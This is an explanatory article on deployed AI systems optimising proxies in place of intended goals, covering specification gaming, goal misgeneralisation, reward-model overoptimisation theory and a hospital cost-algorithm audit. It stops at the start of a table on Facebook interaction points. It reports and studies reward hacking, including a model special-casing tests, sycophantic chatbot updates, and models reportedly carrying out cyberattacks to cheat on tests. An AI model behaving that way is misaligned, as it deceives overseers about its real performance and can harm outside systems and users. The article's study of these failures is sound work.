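# How deployed AI systems have pursued the wrong objective, and how developers reinforced it

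## What it means for a deployed system to pursue the wrong objective

An AI system pursues the wrong objective when it does well on the measure its developers used to train or select it, but badly at what they wanted from it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example. The company trained its models to write in a playful, "nerdy" style for users who chose that setting, but the score it used in training happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. The models soon mentioned goblins more and more often, even to users who had never chosen the setting.

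The playful style OpenAI wanted was the intended goal, meaning what the developers or users of a system want it to achieve. The score was a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the place of the goal. The models were deployed, meaning that people were actually using them. Those people can be the public, paying customers or the developer's own staff.

### Where a system's objective comes from

Developers build a modern AI system as a program with a very large number of adjustable settings, and an automatic procedure changes those settings step by step so that the outputs score better. Developers influence the system's objective mostly by choosing what to score, and do not write the objective into the program directly.

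In supervised learning, developers collect examples and label each one, for instance by marking whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. Training adjusts the system until its answers match the labels. The label itself can be a proxy. A hospital that wants to find its sickest patients may have records of spending but not of how sick each patient is. A system that learns to predict spending will find sick people only as well as spending tracks sickness.

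Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system without giving it right answers. The system tries an output and receives a number, the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In a video game, the number can be the game's score. Conversation has no built-in score, so developers often train a second system, a reward model, to predict how good people would find an answer, and they use its predictions as the reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that developers rely on human judgments because people often find it easier to judge whether an outcome is right than to specify beforehand what would make it right. It also shows how this approach can fail. A simulated robot hand being trained to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, and the person judging the video mistook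 this for a grasp.

A chatbot goes through both kinds of training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company takes a pre-trained model, fine-tunes it on ideal answers written by humans or existing models, and then runs RL with several reward signals at once. These signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The relative weight of the signals also shapes the result, so a company can change what its model does without adding or removing any of them.

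Developers also use measurements after training to decide which model to release. Before a release, OpenAI runs the new model on fixed sets of questions in maths, coding and chat, which it calls "a proxy for how useful our model is". In-house experts try the model, and other staff check its safety. The company then runs A/B tests, giving the new model to a small group of users and looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Choosing a model on such figures works like another coarse round of training, because the version with better figures is released, even though nobody adjusts the model's settings at this stage.

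### Three faults that look alike from outside

A user who gets a bad answer usually cannot tell which of three quite different things has gone wrong.

The proxy may be wrong. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm whose designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI, calls this "goal misspecification".

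A system may also learn the wrong objective even when the reward is right. In the standard demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. They gave the agent 10 points for reaching the coin, which is what they wanted it to do, and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end, still getting past the obstacles as well as before. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward on every training level, so the training had given the agent no reason to prefer the coin. When the coin was in a random place on just 2% of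 the training levels, the agents went for it far more often.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. For Langosco and colleagues, it occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new setting because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the system must be able to do the intended task in the new setting. One of their agents had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot and was penalised repeatedly, which is goal misgeneralisation. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This is an ordinary failure of ability, and it usually does less damage to the agent's score, since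 an agent that does nothing avoids the penalties.

Under their definition, a system pursues a goal if its behaviour fits that goal. The system need not represent the goal internally or desire to reach it. "Pursue" has this sense throughout the study of deployed systems, so a reader who dislikes talk of what machines want can still accept all of the evidence.

Most of this work concerns small agents in games, though Shah and colleagues also list a language model, OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI intended it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but its behaviour was consistent with the goal of being informative even when that did harm. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that methods which choose training levels automatically make goal misgeneralisation less likely. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that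 researchers can show what goes wrong but cannot yet predict how an agent's goal will carry over to new situations.

Finally, a fault may involve no objective at all. In late August 2025, some people who asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude questions in English got replies with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces this to a faulty server configuration, which engineers reversed on 2 September. Training had not taught or rewarded this behaviour, so the model needed no retraining.

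A plain error like this is easy to set apart once someone has found the cause, but it is much harder to tell a wrong proxy from a right reward that generalises wrongly. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, and by that definition the designers who always put the coin at the end of the level specified the task badly. The goblin case involved both problems, because the reward favoured creatures and the habit then spread to conversations where that reward had never applied. Outsiders seldom see the reward used to train a commercial system, so they often cannot tell which of the two problems it has.

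### "Reward hacking" and "specification gaming"

Researchers use these terms differently, so two reports of "reward hacking" may describe different things. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), give "reward hacking" a narrow mathematical sense, in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Rogero uses the term more loosely in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He applies it even to a pneumonia detector that was trained on labelled X-rays without any RL. The detector had learned which hospitals had more pneumonia,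 and it did much worse on scans from unfamiliar places. This case looks closer to the CoinRun agent than to the Lego arm, since the labels were right and the system found a shortcut to them.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that some authors use "reward hacking" only for exploiting rewards during RL training, while others use it for exploiting any scoring method at any time. The paper studies what models do after training. It defines an action as specification gaming if it scores highly on some evaluation but the model's developers or users did not intend it. The paper found such gaming in every leading model it tested.

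A high score changes a model during training but usually not after release. A coding agent that rigs a customer's tests gets no reward for it, so any explanation must lie in the agent's earlier training or in how the customer set the task. From here on, reward hacking therefore means getting a high reward in training through behaviour the developers did not intend. Specification gaming is the wider term for exploiting a flaw in how a task is stated or scored, whether in training or after release. Sycophancy, which is telling users what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, is one form of this in chatbots.

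Even with the terms defined, the behaviours they cover differ a good deal. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, distinguishes between exploiting a learned reward model, exploiting visible test cases, tampering with the environment in which the code runs, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. It warns against combining these into one rate. That seems right, because a chatbot that flatters and an agent that edits its own test file have little in common apart from the high score.

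### Four questions for counting a case

AI systems do plenty of things that people dislike, and most of these are no evidence of a wrong objective. A case counts if the answer to all four of these questions is yes:

1. Is the intended goal on record?
2. Can someone name the proxy?
3. Did the system do well on the proxy and worse on the goal?
4. Did optimisation cause the gap?

Requiring the goal to be on record guards against judging a system by a goal chosen in hindsight. If a company set out to keep people on its site for longer and succeeded, its system did what the company wanted, even if critics object. Comparing the proxy with the goal requires measuring both, and the measurement of the goal is often missing because developers tend to use a proxy when the goal is hard to measure. Showing that optimisation caused the behaviour is the hardest part. Optimisation here includes both training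 and the choice of which version to release, and the best evidence comes from examining the reward itself or comparing the same model before and after training. Claude's stray Thai characters don't qualify as pursuit of a wrong objective, because no proxy favoured them.

The field's best-known example of a system pursuing the wrong objective is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game on which OpenAI trained an RL agent in 2016. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the goal of the game as finishing the race quickly and preferably ahead of the other players. The researchers used the game's score as a proxy, assuming it would reflect that goal, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught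 fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players without needing to finish the course. There is little doubt that the choice of proxy caused this behaviour, since the agent had learned to play by maximising the score.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra that designers add along the way to make a task easier to learn. OpenAI, however, describes them as simply the game's scoring system. If OpenAI's account is right, its researchers trusted an existing score rather than designing a bad reward themselves. Many commercial proxies, such as clicks and thumbs-up ratings, probably arise in the same way.

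The CoastRunners boat was part of an internal benchmark and was never deployed, so it shows that the mechanism is real but not how often it affects products. The CoinRun agent was never deployed either, and it fits the test less neatly because its designers used no proxy. The agent learned one itself, which Langosco and colleagues had to infer from its behaviour. They ran further experiments to check that it had learned to move right and not, say, to reach the wall at the end of the level.

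### How developers come into it

Developers help produce a system's wrong objective, for example by training it with a faulty reward. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote code to fit the particular cases in a test instead of solving the problem. Anthropic attributed this partly to reinforcement learning that had rewarded the behavior.

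Developers can also make mistakes when deciding whether to release a model. In April 2025 OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o because the users who tried it had liked it, although some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company withdrew the update within days because the model was sycophantic.

Developers reinforce unwanted behaviour when they reward it in training or when they choose what to release based on a proxy that favours it. They can do either without intending to or knowing that they are.

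Developers sometimes explicitly permit exploitation as a deliberate countermeasure. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that it is allowed to exploit the task. The exploit may still earn a reward, but the idea is that a model with permission is following instructions, so the training does not also teach it to disobey. Rogero calls this one of the more successful remedies, but adds that it has known gaps and that researchers poorly understand why it works. Outsiders usually need the developer's account of the training to distinguish permitted exploitation from exploitation rewarded by accident, because the two can look identical.

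### Systems below general intelligence

"General intelligence" has no agreed definition, but it loosely means the ability to handle nearly any intellectual task that a person can. Systems that fall short of this range from single-purpose predictors, such as the pneumonia detector, through programs that rank social media posts, to chatbots and the agents of 2026, which write and run software and use the internet with little supervision. Rogero reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests that OpenAI had set them.

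People dispute where to draw the line, and agents of that kind make the dispute harder to settle. The four questions do not depend on the answer, since they apply equally to an X-ray classifier and a coding agent. The room for exploitation grows along the range, from a classifier that can only attach the wrong label to a networked agent that can search for the answer key.

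## Theory of why optimising a proxy can lose the goal

People knew about the problem with proxies long before anyone trained an AI system on one. It is usually stated as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trace the modern wording to a 1996 work by Keith Hoskin.

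Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is too blunt to be much use. Teachers still learn something about their pupils from exams, even though exams are targets. Optimising a proxy may bring a smaller gain than the score suggests, bring no gain, or leave people worse off than if nobody had optimised anything. The mathematics shows which conditions lead to each result.

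### Picking the best of many

The simplest way to optimise is to produce many candidates and keep the one with the highest score. Chatbot developers call this best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring answer.

Suppose each answer has a true value V, but the scorer can only observe a score U = V + E, where E is an error. V and E are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone who picks the answer with the highest score out of 100 can expect that score to be about 3.5, but the answer's true value to be only about 1.8.

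The variances of V and E add up to 2, so U has a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 2.5 times 1.41, or about 3.5. An answer gets the top score partly because it is good and partly because its error is large. V and E vary equally, so on average each contributes half of the winning score.

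Gao and colleagues give the general rule that, when errors are normally distributed, the share of the extra score that is real equals Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)), where V is the true value and E is the error. If the error's standard deviation is twice that of the true value, the share is one fifth. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates then has, on average, a score of 5.6 and a true value of 1.1, both measured from the mean in standard deviations of the true value.

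This is a fairly mild form of Goodhart's law. The top answer's score is higher than its true value, but the answer is still a good choice. Its expected true value also rises with the number of candidates, reaching about 2.7 with 10,000. A developer should expect the top answer to be worse than its score, but can still do well by picking it.

### When a few errors are enormous

That result depends on the bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) use the same sum of value and error, but examine what happens when large errors are less rare because the error is heavy-tailed. This means that the chance of the error exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial returns are a familiar example of a heavy-tailed quantity.

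Suppose a scorer judges answers perfectly, except that one answer in 1,000 triggers a fault that adds a bonus to its score. The bonuses are so large, and vary so much in size, that the answer with the largest bonus always gets the highest score. Because the bonuses are unrelated to quality, an answer that wins this way is, on average, no better than an ordinary one, with a true value of 0.

| Number of answers | True value of the winner, normal errors | True value of the winner, rare huge errors |
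|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The faulty scorer is the better of the two with 10 or 100 answers, because its fault rarely comes up, but it is useless with 10,000. Someone who tested both scorers only on small batches would choose the faulty one.

Kwa and colleagues prove the general version by considering only the answers whose score exceeds some threshold, then raising the threshold. If the error in the score is independent of the true value and heavy-tailed, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value of those answers falls back towards that of an ordinary answer. This happens because a very high score is then more likely to come from a large error than from an excellent answer. If the error is still independent but its tail is light enough, the average true value grows without limit, provided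 that true value has no upper bound.

Even then, optimisation gains nothing, but the highest-scoring answer is no worse on average than one picked at random. Optimisation is worse than doing nothing only if high scores go with low value.

### Hackable proxies

Skalse and colleagues ask whether a developer could choose a proxy that rules out "reward hacking" in the narrow sense described earlier. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy (a rule for how a system acts in each situation) to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. The two are unhackable if a switch that raises the expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward.

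Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares equally about all the rooms but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. The robot has just three policies to choose from.

| Policy | Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Attic, bedroom, kitchen | 3 | 1 |
| B | Bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 0 |
| C | Kitchen | 1 | 0 |

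This proxy is crude because it treats B and C as equal, but it is unhackable, meaning that no switch between the three policies raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

Now suppose the robot acts at random, following A on a quarter of days and C on the rest. It earns an average proxy reward of 0.25 and cleans 1.5 rooms a day, while policy B earns a proxy reward of 0 and cleans 2 rooms a day. Switching from B to the random mixture raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one, so the proxy has become hackable even though neither reward function has changed.

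The main theorem generalises this. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning that it gives all policies the same value. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Random policies let these frequencies vary continuously, so two non-trivial rewards with different rankings will always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The same result holds for policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, because these also form a continuous range. But for a finite list of policies, if at least two behave differently, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without matching the true ranking.

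The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. A bigger reservation is how strict the definition is. Any disagreement between the proxy and the true goal makes the proxy hackable, however small it is and however unlikely training is to come across it. This includes cases where a policy does better on the true goal but worse on the proxy. In the paper's example of a disagreement that needn't worry anyone, a dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable merely because some policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty. The paper describes hackability as "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem is a good reason not to trust a proxy just because its designers were careful, but it doesn't estimate how much damage hacking would do.

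### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues tried to measure how much optimising a proxy harms the intended goal in language models. Their results are from 2022 and concern GPT-3-generation models, but later work still builds on them.

They needed a measure of how far optimisation had changed a model, and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(x) is the probability that the new model gives answer x, and Q(x) is the probability that the starting model gives it, then

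KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. This is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. It is zero when the models behave identically and grows as the new model gives more answers that the old one would rarely have given. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Gao and colleagues calculate the KL divergence for best-of-n sampling as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 3.6 nats for picking the best of 100 answers. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats the same expression as an upper bound, so conversions between n and KL are best regarded as approximate.

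Asking people to judge answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels, and then optimised against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

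Write d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold score. For best-of-n, the curve that fitted was

R(d) = d(a − bd),

in which a sets how fast the true score improves at first and b how strongly it bends back down. The peak comes at d = a/2b, and the whole gain has gone by d = a/b. Take a = 1 and b = 0.2 as an illustration. The true score then peaks at d = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. It returns to its starting level at d = 5. Reaching that point would take roughly 200 billion answers per question, so with these numbers nobody using best-of-n would ever get there. The more practical lesson is that 100 answers already secure about 94% of the greatest possible gain.

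Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then found that it held for n up to 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a curve fitted to existing points. Reinforcement learning followed a different formula, R(d) = d(a − b log d), and used much more KL for the same progress, so KL is a poor way to compare how hard two different methods have optimised. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the true score declined less. Making the optimised model larger hardly changed the amount of over-optimisation.

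Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where length helps. The researchers had seen optimised models write very long answers where short ones would have been preferable. Ordinary noise cannot explain the fall, because under the normal-error rule the true value always rises with the score.

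#### Whether a limit on KL helps

Developers commonly subtract a KL penalty from the reward, hoping to keep the model where the proxy is reliable. Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that this worked no better than stopping training early, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings.

Kwa and colleagues show that the hope is not justified in general. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average reward, however high, with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. Suppose the chance that an answer scores above x falls as 1/x³. A model that gives answers scoring over 1,000 once in every 1,000 answers raises its average by about a point or more, with a KL divergence of around 0.013 nats. If scores followed a standard bell curve, giving such answers equally often would require a divergence of about 500 nats. In the heavy-tailed case, the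 model earns a high average reward even though it behaves almost exactly as before and is no more useful.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly did not find them. They also searched for text that would get extremely high scores. A model that produced the highest-scoring text from this search in 1% of its responses would have moved more than 13 nats from its starting point and gained less than 0.03 in reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it cannot exclude rarer and larger errors. A developer can also remove the heavy tail by capping the reward. Capping suits some tasks but not others. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid its largest losses.

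If errors in reward models are light-tailed, the theory seems to predict steady improvement, but Gao and colleagues saw decline. Kwa and colleagues think the problem is the assumption that errors are independent of an answer's true quality, since the features that produce large errors may also make an answer worse. Independence matters even when the scorer is right on average. For example, a scorer might judge very good and very bad answers exactly but make large errors, up or down, on middling ones. As selection gets stronger, the highest scores eventually all go to middling answers that were scored too high by chance, and further selection still yields middling answers.

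#### What later work confirmed and changed

The same rise and fall can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices between answers. It uses GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score and finds that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the result is not strong evidence for the exact formula.

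The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a result that early improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of best-of-n and similar methods. That result must depend on assumptions about the proxy's errors, because no decline occurs when the errors are independent and normal.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They studied how the amount of human feedback limits the gain, where Gao and colleagues had found no clean pattern. In their theory, the gain cannot exceed a multiple of √min(K, log M), where K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons between answers. Optimising beyond K ≈ log M adds risk without raising this limit. More data raises the limit slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million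 raises it by only about 40%, even if every comparison is relevant to the question at hand.

Their measurements, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, fit the square root of log M well, but plain log M fit equally well for the smallest proxy model. The diminishing benefit of more data is much better established than the precise curve. Aouad and colleagues also cite work in which combining several reward models, or scoring pessimistically, reduced over-optimisation.

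Sometimes performance on the real goal falls without rising first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes the training of a legal-reasoning model whose proxy reward climbed while its accuracy fell. Of 320 held-out examples, 141 went from right to wrong after training and only 4 from wrong to right. The model's answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. At three early checkpoints, accuracy on a smaller set was already dropping, from 50% to 44% to 33%, with logged KL values below 0.01. Those values may be averages per word fragment, in which case they are not comparable with Gao and colleagues' figures for whole answers. Even so, a developer who relied on an early rise in accuracy to warn of a later fall would have missed the problem.

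### What the score leaves out

A proxy can also measure one part of the goal well and ignore the rest. Economists had studied this problem in people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop whatever the tests did not cover, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

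In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer pays according to whatever it can measure. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each task to maximise pay minus the burden of the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom concentrate on the case where this burden depends only on total effort, so a teacher finds an hour of test practice as hard as an hour of discussion. A bonus for test scores then draws hours away from discussion. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the case for rewarding any other task that competes with it for time. The best contract may be a fixed wage, even when test scores are accurate and teachers respond strongly to money.

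That advice makes sense because a teacher on a fixed wage still does a good deal of useful work. The nearest equivalent for an AI system would be to optimise it lightly and rely on what it had already learned. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting jobs so that one person does the measurable tasks and another does the rest. Their paper describes an early case of cheating on a benchmark. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her classes answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

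*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) applies this idea to machines. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the system's objective includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, increasing one attribute eventually reduces another.

In their example, the designers of a content recommendation site care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so only these go into the objective. Suppose the site starts with 3 for each of them and 6 for each of the others, a total of 18. Shifting resources towards the measured pair helps at first, and the total reaches its maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. But the objective is highest when revenue and engagement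 are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

Their first theorem shows that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Their second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can become arbitrarily large. Any change to the world, taken far enough, must become either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns and rising costs satisfy the first condition, given some technical assumptions. Changing the weights of the measured qualities can cause a similar shift, as it did in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

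This argument makes two strong assumptions, that the system pushes its objective all the way to the limit and that the objective stays fixed throughout. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that relaxing either assumption helps. If the system can hold the omitted attributes constant, every gain on the proxy is a real gain, but nobody knows how to do this for a long list of unwritten attributes. People can also keep revising the objective to cover whatever currently matters most. This guarantees improvement as long as the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. Similarly, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning implies that, under simple assumptions, retraining the reward model on fresh judgments during optimisation raises the final true score.

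### From possible failures to actual ones

None of these results gives a failure rate for deployed systems. Applying the theorem about heavy tails to a commercial chatbot would require knowing how its reward model's errors are distributed at the extremes, and whether they coincide with poor answers. Kwa and colleagues could only partially examine even open models. Applying the omitted-value model to a social media feed would require a measure of the community's well-being.

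A flawed proxy does not always lead to reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers built imperfect proxies by hand for nine settings, and optimisation led to reward hacking in five. That rate is weak evidence about ordinary products, because the researchers built the proxies to study the problem, and product developers may stop optimising early, change the reward or test the result before release.

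Gao and colleagues also point out that their experiments with gold reward models capture only the mismatch between the proxy and the labels. In a real product, the labels come from people, who may choose an answer because it looks right. The measured curves don't include any harm from this, so a deployed chatbot's true score could peak earlier than they suggest, or could be the wrong thing to measure.

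## Audits and field experiments on health-care allocation and social media feeds

Outsiders rarely get the data to measure a deployed system's intended goal separately from the proxy that stands in for it. One group of researchers got such data for software that helps American hospitals decide which patients need extra care.

### A tool that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive and limited, so health systems use commercial software to score patients and pick out those who seem to need a place most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used products.

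The product predicts a patient's total medical costs for the next year from a year of the patient's insurance claims. The data include diagnoses, procedures, drugs, costs, age and sex, but not race. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling other patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

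Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. They had the tool's inputs, its scores and the quantity it was predicting, along with medical records showing how ill each patient became. This let them compare the health of Black and White patients with the same score.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, and White patients had 3.8. These counts depend partly on what doctors choose to record, but laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Going by earlier medical studies, the difference in blood pressure alone implies a 7.6% difference in death rates, and the difference in diabetes implies a 30% difference.

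On cost, the tool did well for both groups. Black patients in the top 5% of scores went on to cost $35,541 a year on average and White patients $34,059. If R is the score, C the later cost and H the later burden of illness, then approximately

E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, White], but E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White],

where E[C | R, Black] means the average cost of Black patients with score R. A developer who checked only the left-hand equation would have found almost nothing wrong.

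#### Why cost understates need

Care for the hospital's Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist appointments but more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients were insured, so lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may struggle to get to a clinic or take time away from work and children. They also point to discrimination by doctors and distrust of the health system. In one trial they cite, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, and those with a Black doctor took up more recommended preventive care.

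Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending a year on a White patient but only $1,600 on a Black patient, and the programme takes everyone whose predicted cost is at least $8,000. A White patient then qualifies with four conditions, while a Black patient needs five. Even a perfect forecast of cost would produce this result.

The error consistently disadvantages one group, unlike the random errors in the simplest models of Goodhart's law, so it does not average out over many patients. It also does not depend on selecting only the most extreme scores, since Obermeyer and colleagues found the disparity at every cut-off above the 50th percentile.

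#### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the choice of cost as the label mattered by training three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method for each and again leaving out race. One model predicted total cost, another predicted the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The researchers then examined the top 3% of patients by each model's scores, using data not used in training.

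| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models selected patients who were both expensive and ill, and a developer could have defended any of them. But the share of Black patients among those selected was nearly twice as high with the illness model as with the cost model. Only the label differed, so this is unusually direct evidence that the choice of proxy caused the gap.

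The paper's abstract gives a larger figure: correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who qualify automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation relies on how ill people turned out to be, which can't be known in advance, so the table is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by changing the label.

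Doctors made the final decision on many of the places, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Drawing patients at random from each band of scores, in the same proportions as actual enrolment, would have made the share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health in each band would have made it 26.9%.

#### The case for using cost, and the manufacturer's response

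Cost was an understandable choice, because the programmes exist partly to save money and insurers already keep detailed records of spending. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, compared the ten most widely used tools by how accurately they predicted cost. The manufacturer had adopted its industry's usual measure, much as OpenAI's researchers had trusted the score in CoastRunners.

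The researchers argue, however, that the programmes mainly prevent medical crises and increase spending on primary care and help at home. Total cost is therefore a poor target for prediction even when the purpose is to save money. Their alternative, counting chronic conditions, is also a proxy. It shows who is ill, but health systems only assume that the sickest patients will benefit most from a place in a programme.

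Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its national data, covering 3,695,943 patients with commercial insurance, and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the model. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

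That figure comes from testing a revised model on the manufacturer's data and does not measure who got places afterwards. In 2019 the two sides were still working to include such changes in a future version. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a later analysis of the same case, describes predicting future spending as common practice in tools of this kind.

Obermeyer and colleagues expect the same fault in other fields. For example, software that predicts crime learns from recorded crime, which partly reflects where the police look. Hiring software may learn from supervisors' ratings, which can be prejudiced.

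### Facebook's points for interaction

The purpose of a social media feed is easier to dispute than that of a hospital tool. In late 2017 Facebook's users were liking, commenting on and resharing posts less than before, according to CNN's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, which draws on internal company documents. In December the company planned to rank posts by a new measure called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

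The public explanation came from Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, the stream of posts that users see when they open Facebook. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, he wrote that the company wanted people to have more opportunities to interact with those they care about, and that the feed would favour posts that start conversations.

The formula gave points for each kind of interaction. CNN reports these values for the first half of 2018:

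| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
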